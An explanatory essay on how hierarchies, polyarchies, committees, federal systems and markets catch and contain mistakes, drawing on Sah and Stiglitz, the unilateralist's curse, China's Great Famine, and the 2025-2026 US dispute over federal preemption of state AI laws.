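The polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy when a bad project loses little compared with what a good one gains. With 100 good projects that each gain 100 and 100 bad ones that each lose 50, the polyarchy earns 9,600 − 2,550 = 7,050 and the hierarchy earns 6,400 − 450 = 5,950. If each bad project loses 100 instead, the polyarchy earns 4,500 and the hierarchy earns 5,500. The polyarchy accepts 32 more good projects and 42 more bad ones, so it earns more when the loss from a bad project is less than 32/42, or about 0.76, of the gain from a good one. Sah and Stiglitz thought that unprofitable ideas typically outnumber profitable ones. With three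 bad projects for every good one, the break-even point falls to about 0.25.

Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, offer an intuitive way to see this. Whenever both evaluators would agree about a project, the two arrangements treat it identically. They differ only over split verdicts, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. So the polyarchy is better if the projects that divide opinion are, on average, worth having. Let *g* be the share of projects that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that one evaluator accepts a good and a bad project. The polyarchy earns more when

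*gGp*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *g*)*Lq*(1 − *q*).

If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, this reduces to *p* + *q* < 1, which means the polyarchy does better when evaluators are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. A second evaluator can then approve good projects that the first rejected. If evaluators are instead more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, it is better to have a second evaluator check what the first accepts.

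The model assumes that the evaluators judge independently. If the second evaluator instead copies the first one's decision half the time, whatever the project, the hierarchy accepts 72% of good projects and 19.5% of bad ones, and the polyarchy accepts 88% and 40.5%. The gap between the arrangements halves for both good and bad projects, so the break-even point stays at 0.76. Correlated mistakes of this kind make the choice of arrangement matter less but don't change which one is better.

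Evaluators may also adjust their standards to the arrangement they work in. In an earlier version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modeled evaluators who each see a noisy estimate of a project's value and accept the project if the estimate clears a bar. The firms in the polyarchy set a higher bar than the bureaus in the hierarchy, because a firm knows that nobody will recheck the projects it accepts and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees.

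This can reverse the earlier result that a worse mix of projects favors the hierarchy. In one worked case, the errors have a maximum size, so no bad project can get an estimate above a certain level. When bad projects are common enough, both organizations require an estimate above that level and accept no bad projects. If a good project gets such an estimate half the time, the hierarchy accepts 50% of good projects and the polyarchy accepts 75%, because a good project has two chances in the polyarchy. But if even a terrible project can occasionally look excellent, no bar keeps out every bad project, and the size of the possible loss matters again.

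### Committees and bigger organizations

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them vote for it. If each member votes for the project with probability *p*, the committee accepts it with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. When *k* = 1, the committee accepts the same projects as a polyarchy, and when *k* = *n*, it accepts the same ones as a hierarchy. With the evaluators from the earlier example, the results are:

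| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 64% | 9% |
| Two-unit polyarchy | 96% | 51% |
| Committee of three, one vote needed | 99% | 66% |
| Committee of three, majority needed | 90% | 22% |
| Committee of three, all votes needed | 51% | 3% |
| Two rival firms, each a two-level hierarchy | 87% | 17% |

The majority committee and the pair of rival hierarchies each do better than a single evaluator at both tasks. Sah and Stiglitz see the rival hierarchies as a loose picture of a market economy, where firms compete but each has its own chain of approval. They show that an organization could screen projects perfectly by adding enough such layers, and that only the cost of the evaluations prevents it. Perfect screening also requires every added evaluator to judge independently, which would be hard to arrange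 in practice. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise found that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually not the best organizations available.

A committee should require more votes when bad projects do more harm. For the committee of three, with equal numbers of good and bad projects, one vote is the best rule if the loss from a bad project is between about 2% and 22% of the gain from a good one. Below 2%, the committee should accept everything without review. A majority is best up to a loss of about twice the gain, and unanimity is best beyond that. A larger committee should also require more votes, though the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. If members are equally likely to make either mistake, it should require roughly one more vote for every two members added.

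A hierarchy can respond to larger losses by adding levels. If a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, the two-level hierarchy in the example loses money overall. Leaving aside the cost of evaluation, four levels are then best, and they accept 41% of the good projects and 0.8% of the bad ones. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, six levels are best, and they reject about three quarters of the good projects. Protecting against very harmful mistakes this way becomes expensive, mainly because the hierarchy rejects so many good projects.

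Evaluation also takes time and money. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad projects, each project gets an average of 1.55 evaluations in the hierarchy, 1.45 in the polyarchy and always two in a two-member committee. Committees therefore become less attractive as evaluation gets more expensive, but they save time because all members evaluate a project at once. A hierarchy is the slowest of the three because it passes projects up one level at a time, which fits the evidence that powerful chief executives can be useful in a crisis.

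Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, use both rules. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers* that major firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment but require a majority for later-stage ones. The firms say they do this to catch outliers. The model implies the same policy, since an investor in a tiny startup can lose only the money it put in but may gain many times as much. But according to Hacamo (2025), a study of startup judges by Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray found that consensus rules pick better startups on average, while a single-champion rule may be better at finding exceptional ones.

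Changing the rule may also change how people vote. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson had missed many companies that later succeeded, and decided that one vote would be enough to invest. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses the case to explain why a new threshold may not have the intended effect. The stricter firms in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy suggest one reason, which is that partners may be more careful when a single vote commits the firm's money. Even so, *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012), a study of more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds, found that the way a fund organized its decisions affected how many investments it made and how often it made each kind of mistake.

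### The unilateralist's curse

Sah and Stiglitz mostly assumed that the profit from one project doesn't depend on other projects. They noted that when one organization's decision affects others, the case for a hierarchy may be stronger, but they didn't pursue this in detail.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied an extreme version of independent choice, in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. They argue that a harmful action is likely when many well-meaning actors can each take it alone, because only one of them has to misjudge it. They call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

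One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm." Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin could act alone, so it didn't matter how many other landowners had thought it a bad idea.

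In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is the same for everyone and may be negative. Each of *N* actors estimates this value with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one actor takes a harmful action is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

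Suppose that *V* = −1 and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then gets it wrong only if its error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that the harmful action happens rises from about 16% with one actor to 29% with two, 50% with four and 82% with ten, even though none of the actors is selfish or biased toward acting.

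This is Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy with *N* units, except that any one unit's mistake harms the whole group. Because one mistake is enough to harm everyone, correlated mistakes lower the chance of harm here, even though they make diversification less useful. If the four actors always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful action would drop back to 16%, because they would in effect be making a single decision.

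The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an action. If four actors each hold a veto and the action has a true value of +1, at least one wrongly blocks it about 50% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, and the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many Security Council vetoes reflect national interest rather than honest mistakes.

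### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity." Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good, or block an action alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias that the unilateralist's curse creates. The paper describes several ways to follow the principle.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and discuss it. This can fail because they may not know who the others are, because people often disagree even after full discussion, or because the evidence itself is dangerous to share, as with instructions for making a virus more deadly.

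An actor can also correct for the curse on his own by asking what the action is probably worth if he is the most optimistic person in the group, much as a sensible bidder bids below his own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate each actor should require before acting if the true values of possible actions also follow a standard normal distribution. Two actors should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. For four actors, this cuts the chance that an action worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. Few real decisions come with numerical estimates, however, and people aren't good at this kind of calculation.

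A third option is for actors to keep their own opinions but let some other procedure decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." They might obey existing laws, or hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how one would turn out. Even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias toward action. For five actors with the same errors as before, the chances are:

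| Who decides | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| One chosen person | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Group pools its estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote is much safer than independent action and far less obstructive than requiring unanimity. Deciding who should vote is harder. If three companies can each do something that affects millions of people, a two-to-one vote to proceed leaves out nearly everyone at risk. People who decided long ago that an action was wrong may also never have acquired the means to take it, so a vote among those who can act will tend to favor action.

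### Is acting alone usually a good thing?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done harm in the past, because many advances came from people who defied the majority. In an earlier draft, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggested that defiance may have worked out well because older societies were so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness, or because humanity took one big gamble on science and got lucky. If it was luck, the principle is still sound, but if people remain too deferential, following it could make matters worse.

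Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that conformity, loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding improvements already hold people back, and that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, he thinks the dangers are already widely understood. He wants people who oppose an action to point to specific harms instead of appealing to the curse.

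Some of his examples don't fit the model. Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis, defied people who were committing abuses. The curse concerns people who all want the common good but disagree about how to achieve it. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, is a better example. His proposal took little effort and was easy to abandon if it proved wrong, unlike the release of rabbits. The historical record cannot include a mistake that killed everyone, so a good record so far is weak evidence about actions that could do that.

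Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already control much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing even if others would not, because the later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, most entrepreneurs who defy common opinion will fail, but a market economy depends on their trying. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such safeguards are missing. His example of poor regulation is leaded gasoline, whose harm governments in the 1920s were in no position to catch. He also distinguishes large technology companies, which can release something to huge numbers of people before regulators react, from small ones, whose mistakes are easier to undo.

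### When a mistake cannot be undone

These arguments are consistent if the loss from a bad project depends on how long it takes to stop it. Suppose a good project gains 10 a year for twenty years and a bad one loses 10 a year. If people stop the bad one after two years, it loses 20 while the good one gains 200. The ratio of loss to gain is then 0.1, far below the 0.76 at which the two-unit polyarchy and the two-level hierarchy break even. If nobody can stop the bad project, the ratio is 1, and the hierarchy is better. If the bad project also harms the whole world while the good one would benefit only its customers, the ratio could reach 10 or 100, and even two levels of approval are too few.

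Independent choice is safer when mistakes are small, local and reversible, as they are in many business decisions. When a bad restaurant closes, its owner and investors bear most of the loss. Required approval is safer when one mistake harms everyone for good, as with the release of an organism that spreads by itself. Reversibility also depends on how quickly people notice a problem, so a slow, invisible poison can do as much harm as something physically impossible to undo.

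Rejecting a good project can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug, but somebody can usually propose a rejected idea again. If the two-level hierarchy in the example judged each proposal afresh, two attempts would get 87% of good projects through, with some delay. Ten attempts would also get 61% of bad projects through. A strict approval rule therefore protects people from permanent harm only if applicants cannot keep asking until somebody approves a bad project by mistake.

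Approval also has to bind everyone who could act. Bostrom and colleagues note that if researchers obey their own country's laws, the unilateralist's curse recurs among countries, because the most permissive one decides for the world. One government's veto over the training of powerful AI models would have the same problem. A veto that bound everyone would concentrate a great deal of power, and the people holding it would make mistakes too.

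Some groups have required common approval only for the dangerous part of their work. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this short moratorium until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on the conditions for resuming the research.

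## How federalism limits and corrects mistakes

Federal systems leave many decisions to regional governments, so a policy that one region rejects can still go ahead in another, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. But each region decides mainly for its own residents, so a bad choice usually does less damage than Austin's release of rabbits did. Supporters of federalism expect that a bad policy will stay within one region, that other regions will show what would have happened without it, and that people and firms will move away from it.

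### Containing, comparing and leaving

Brandeis made the best-known case for containment in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). An Oklahoma law required a license to make and sell ice, and the state could refuse one if existing companies already met demand. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis dissented, writing in a passage McConnell quotes that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory." He did not endorse the law itself, which shielded established ice companies from new rivals, and he called the objections to such controls "obvious and grave." But if the law was a mistake, the resulting high ice prices would be limited to Oklahoma.

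Ice prices in Texas would also give a rough idea of what ice would have cost in Oklahoma without the law. A national government that changes a policy everywhere can only compare the country before and after, and anything else that changed in the meantime muddles the result. Neighboring regions share most of those other changes. In April 1992, with the economy weak, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour while Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. David Neumark and William Wascher disputed this using payroll records, so comparing neighbors doesn't always settle the argument.

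Leaving protects the people who go and can put pressure on the government they leave behind. McConnell points out that each new taxpayer reduces everyone else's share of government's overhead costs, so regions have a reason to adopt policies that attract people and jobs. Economists call this the Tiebout effect, after Charles Tiebout. It is stronger for states than for nations because moving to another state is easier than emigrating. But mistakes create this pressure only if people notice them and care about them more than their jobs and families. Hirschman argued that the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively, so departures can make protest less effective.

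### When local decisions are better

McConnell illustrates the advantage of local choice with two imaginary states of 100 people each. In State A, 70 people want to ban sports betting, and in State B, 40 do. A national majority vote bans it everywhere, which pleases 110 people and displeases 90. If each state decides for itself, A bans betting, B allows it, and 130 people are pleased.

The economist Wallace Oates generalized this in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) as the decentralization theorem. If a public service has no spillovers between regions and a local government can provide it as cheaply as the central government can, then letting each region have the amount its residents want is at least as efficient as providing any single amount everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the central government cannot treat regions differently. This is the easiest assumption to doubt, since national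 governments often vary their policies from place to place.

Oates's theorem is about differences in what people want, and it takes for granted that governments deliver it correctly. Mistakes are easy to add. Suppose region *i* does best with an amount *qᵢ*, and that providing *q* instead causes a loss of

(*b*/2)(*q* − *qᵢ*)²,

where *b* measures how costly it is to be wrong. The best single amount for the whole country is the average of the *qᵢ*. Let *D* be the standard deviation of the *qᵢ*, *C* the typical error a central government makes in hitting that average, and *L* the typical error a local government makes in hitting its own target. Local decisions then cause smaller losses on average when

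*L*² < *D*² + *C*².

With *D* = 10 and *C* = 5, local governments do better than the center as long as their typical error is below about 11.2, more than twice the center's. If regions need almost the same thing, as with the safe dose of a drug, *D* might be only 1. The limit then drops to 5.1, and the more competent government should decide.

In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast listed the conditions a federal system has to meet to protect markets from its own governments. He called the result market-preserving federalism:

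1. Each level of government has a defined area of authority.
2. Some durable arrangement stops either level from taking over the other's powers.
3. Regional governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
4. Goods, workers and capital move freely between regions.
5. Regional governments face a hard budget constraint, which means that they cannot print money or borrow without limit, and that nobody rescues them if they overspend.

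The fourth condition makes exit possible, and the fifth makes a region pay for its own mistakes. California's high-speed rail project shows why the fifth matters. McConnell writes that Californians eagerly accepted about $3.5 billion of federal seed money, but soured on the project when cost estimates passed $128 billion and it became clear the state would pay all or most of it. He argues that if Washington had kept paying, California would happily have kept building.

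### The Great Leap Forward

China in the late 1950s met almost none of these conditions. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country within a few years. The Communist Party merged farms into communes of thousands of households, moved millions of people from the fields into steelmaking and construction, and told farmers to plant seeds much closer together than before. No province could opt out, and the government restricted peasants' right to move. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts rural deaths from the famine at between 16.5 and 45 million.

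False harvest reports hid the failure. The party had purged many officials as "rightists" in 1957, and those who remained had good reason to show their loyalty by announcing record harvests. The government claimed 375 million tons of grain for 1958 and based its grain collection on the inflated reports. Later official figures put the harvest at about 200 million tons.

Rigid collection rules then turned a bad harvest into mass starvation. As Meng and colleagues explain, the government set regional quotas from the harvest it expected, took larger shares from more productive regions, and could not adjust them when the real harvest came in. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in kilograms of grain per person, for a government that takes all of the expected harvest above 250.

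| | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
| Quota | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, 20% below expectations | 320 | 240 |
| Grain left to eat | 170 | 190 |

If people need 175 kilograms to survive, the average of 180 is enough to feed everyone, yet people in the richer region starve. If the government had based quotas on the actual harvest, both regions would have kept at least 240.

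Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Rural areas as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, so the shortage must have been very uneven. During the famine, though in no other years, more people died where farmers produced more food per head. Meng and colleagues conclude that the quota system was necessary to produce this pattern and caused a substantial part of the deaths. Farmers and village officials knew how much grain they had, the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, but had no authority to act on it.

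Provinces still differed widely. Anhui's official death rate in 1960 was 68.6 per thousand people, compared with 25.4 nationally. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed part of the variation to the careers of provincial leaders. Some leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were only alternates, who stood to gain a great deal from promotion. The rate of excess grain collection was about 3% higher under alternates, which Kung and Chen linked to about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people. They estimated that political rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

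These numbers may be unreliable. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors, including inaccurate reporting of how some of its models were set up. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different design, comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should otherwise be similar. The difference in grain collection between these leaders was three times as large as the difference between full and alternate members as a whole, which suggests that officials on the verge of promotion took the most grain.

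Kung describes these as disastrous results of a dictator's "well-intended policies," which makes Mao's original plan a mistake. But the officials who starved their provinces to win promotion committed abuses, and the party's leaders made both the mistake and the abuses hard to correct. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a new purge. Dividing China into provinces gave it little protection because provincial leaders competed to please the same superior.

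Real provincial experiments helped when the center allowed them. In 1961 Anhui let households farm their own plots, and Mao ended it the next year. After his death the province tried again, and by the early 1980s the practice had spread across nearly all of rural China.

A free press and opposition parties may also help prevent a disaster like this. The economist Amartya Sen credited them with India's freedom from major famine after independence, because they embarrass a government that lets people starve. But he and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as the Chinese famine had. China's system produced a far worse catastrophe but lower death rates in normal years, so Sah's distinction between volatility and the average matters here too.

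### Unified China and divided Europe

Economic historians have found a similar trade-off over a much longer period. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years between AD 0 and 1800, while no empire after Rome held much of Europe together for more than a few decades. By 1300 Europe had 114 independent states. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) traces the difference to geography. Steppe nomads severely threatened China from one direction, which favored a large state that could pay for a strong frontier defense. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, and no single capital could deal with all of them.

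Wars were more common in Europe but deadlier in China, where they could bring down the whole empire at once. Before 1750, five wars in China each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. China lost roughly 30 million people, close to a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol invasions. It lost up to another quarter when the Yuan dynasty fell in the fourteenth century. After the fall of Rome, Europe's only continent-wide collapse was the Black Death.

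Europe's steadiness came with higher taxes every year, because its many states each had to maintain armies, largely against one another. Ko and colleagues estimate that European taxes per person were about four times as high as China's. In 1750, taxes came to about 27% of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6% in China. Low taxes and freedom from wars between neighboring states let China's population grow faster in peacetime.

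Ko and colleagues think the repeated collapses hurt China more in the end. In an earlier version of the article, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2014) explain that premodern knowledge existed mostly in people's heads, so a region that lost a third of its people also lost techniques that had taken generations to develop. They also cite the historian Joel Mokyr on thinkers such as Descartes, Hobbes and Bayle, who escaped persecution by crossing a border, whereas a Chinese scholar in trouble with the emperor had fewer places to go.

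It is hard to tell how much of this difference unification caused, since nomadic attacks both pushed China toward unity and killed huge numbers of people. The timing supports Ko and colleagues, because population swings looked similar in the two regions before AD 400, when empires ruled both, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. They diverged only after China reunited and Europe stayed divided. But the population figures are rough, and most of the shocks were invasions rather than leaders' mistakes. The comparison is therefore better evidence that diversification is valuable in general than that a divided continent corrects bad policies faster.

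### Do American states learn from one another?

Correction depends on officials in one region copying what worked elsewhere and dropping what didn't. The best American evidence that they do is a 2006 study of the Children's Health Insurance Program by the political scientist Craig Volden. He found that states tended to copy the designs of states that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance.

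The broader record is less encouraging. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied how more than 700 policies spread among the states. From the 1950s through the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was mainly whether nearby states had already adopted it. Since about 2000, the best predictor has been whether politically similar states had, so a state's choices now depend much more on which party runs it.

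If Republican states copy only Republican states and Democratic states only Democratic ones, the country loses much of its diversification. In the extreme case, fifty states act as two blocs. If one decision-maker would give a standard deviation of 10, fifty independent states would reduce it to 1.4, but two independent blocs only to 7.1. Comparing states also becomes harder, because those that adopt a law then differ from the others in many other ways. Some of this division may reflect voters in different states wanting different things, and Oates would call that kind of division a success.

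Experiments with local officials help explain why good results spread slowly. Volden, Daniel Butler and colleagues (2017) found that American city officials were less willing to learn about policies that went against their ideology. This difference shrank when officials heard that a policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it.

Even cities that run their own tests often ignore the results. DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested small changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested versions only 27% of the time, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Whether a city already sent the message seems to have mattered more. Cities kept the change 67% of the time when the trial had altered an existing message, compared with 12% when the message was new.

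### Objections to federalism

States also have a weak incentive to experiment. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that a state bears the whole cost of a failed experiment, while every other state can copy a successful one for free. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and its result is worth $3 million to each of the fifty states. The country would gain $140 million, but the state that ran the trial would lose $7 million, so each state waits for another to go first. A national government can get around this by paying for trials or requiring them. In the 1980s and 1990s the federal government let states depart from federal welfare rules if they evaluated the results, often by randomly assigning families to the old or new rules.

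The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues in *The Architecture of Government* (2007) that a central government can try different policies in different regions, so the benefits of experimenting do not require independent regions. He doubts that there is any general case for decentralization, because each standard argument for it depends on special conditions. In 2005 he and Hongbin Cai also showed that competition for investment can make some regional governments worse. If one region starts with better ports or schools, a poorer one may decide that it cannot win investors and stop trying to please them.

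Competition between regions can also push all of them toward the same bad policy. McConnell gives two examples. A state that offers generous welfare risks attracting poor people and driving away the rich taxpayers who fund it, so every state may spend less on welfare than nearly all its citizens want. In product liability, states have moved toward rules that favor plaintiffs, because such rules help a state's own residents mostly at the expense of manufacturers elsewhere. He concedes that it is often impossible to tell a race to the top from a race to the bottom, because the answer depends on which policies one prefers.

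Spillovers like these make mistakes harder to contain, but neighbors sometimes find ways to manage the spillovers. D'Amato's article in The Hill draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who found that people who share a resource often develop their own rules for using it, without a market or a central authority. Farmers on one irrigation canal can do this more easily than fifty states that share an atmosphere.

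Local elites can also capture a small government more easily than a large one, as Madison feared. Segregation in the American South is the gravest example, though it was an abuse rather than a mistake. About six million Black Southerners left the region between 1910 and 1970, but segregation lasted until federal courts and the federal civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 dismantled it.

A national government that rescues regions from their debts turns local mistakes into national ones. Jonathan Rodden's *Hamilton's Paradox* (2006) describes how this happened in Brazil, where the states borrowed heavily and the federal government repeatedly took over their debts. Rodden argues that regions funded mostly by the center are the most tempted to overborrow, since lenders and voters expect the center to step in. In the 1840s, by contrast, the US Congress refused to bail out eight states that had defaulted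 after borrowing for canals, railroads and banks. That refusal met Weingast's fifth condition, and many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

### Who should regulate AI in the United States

By late 2026 Americans had been arguing for more than a year over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Congress had passed no general law for AI developers, so states had written their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were looking for votes for similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

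President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025, which created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

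The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest AI developers to be open about risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not add substantive obligations for developers in those three areas, but they would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

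Supporters of one national standard worry mainly about states' mistakes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and that Obernolte wants oversight that doesn't undermine innovation. Their argument is strongest when a company sells the same model in every state. If one state imposes a costly and useless rule on how companies develop models, users everywhere may pay for it, much as people in other states pay for California's pork rules.

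Opponents worry more about a federal mistake that no state could correct. EPIC called the White House's proposed framework for a national law "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." If EPIC is right, a federal override would apply one weak rule everywhere and block the stricter state laws that might reveal its faults. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and in Brandeis's view that is the best reason to let states try different ones.

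Colorado's experience shows how hard it is to learn from such trials. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring. The state delayed the law, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect or any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have corrected a mistake or given in to pressure, but the original law never produced results that other states could compare.

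The two sides also disagree about the form an override should take. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The table compares this with the other options.

| Arrangement | One state's rule is too weak | One state's rule is too strict | The federal rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| States decide alone | Harm can reach other states | Costs can reach other states | There is no federal rule |
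| Federal floor | The federal minimum applies | Costs can reach other states | States can strengthen a weak rule but not relax a strict one |
| Single federal standard | The federal rule applies | The federal rule applies | The mistake applies everywhere |

A floor makes most sense if weak rules would do much more harm than strict ones, for example if a lightly regulated laboratory could cause a disaster far beyond its own state. A single standard makes more sense if the greater danger is that strict rules will block useful products. Under a floor, someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, and companies and states would probably fight over that in court.

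Congress was not close to settling any of this at the end of 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Until a bill becomes law, states can keep writing their own AI laws, though the Justice Department may challenge them in court.

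## How competitive markets limit and correct mistakes

Much of the case for markets as a check on mistakes is that a company may go out of business if it makes a bad product, while a state government continues to exist after passing a bad law.

### Lost money and lost customers

In April 1985 Coca-Cola changed the formula of its main drink after taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, most of whom preferred the new version. Thousands of customers complained, and some bought Pepsi instead. The company brought the old drink back within three months. Customers had gone without it for a few weeks, and Coca-Cola's shareholders bore the remaining cost of the mistake.

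The total harm from a bad product depends on how many people use it and how quickly they leave. Let *h* be the harm it would do in a year if everyone in the market used it, *s* the seller's share of the market, and *c* the fraction of its remaining customers who leave each year. The harm is *sh* in the first year, (1 − *c*)*sh* in the second, and so on, which adds up to

*sh*/*c*.

Suppose a faulty product would do harm *h* each year if the whole market used it. A seller with 10% of the market that loses half its remaining customers each year does 0.2*h* of harm in total. A seller with 90% of the market that loses 5% each year does 18*h*, or ninety times as much. Its larger share accounts for a factor of nine and its customers' slowness to leave for a factor of ten. A market with many sellers can therefore still be bad at correcting mistakes if customers rarely switch. These totals assume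 that the seller never fixes the product and that customers who leave find something better.

### Prices and selection

Buyers and sellers also adjust to one another's mistakes through prices. Hayek used the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it, the price rises. Some manufacturers use less tin, others switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes expand. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. A central planner would have to learn of the change and then work out how much tin each user should give up.

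When one supplier misjudges its stock and fails to deliver, another steps in because it can profit. Hayek admitted that these adjustments are never perfect and work less well when prices are rigid. Prices can also spread a mistake. In the mid-2000s, American builders put up too many houses because prices were high, and prices were high partly because buyers and lenders wrongly believed that house prices would not fall nationwide.

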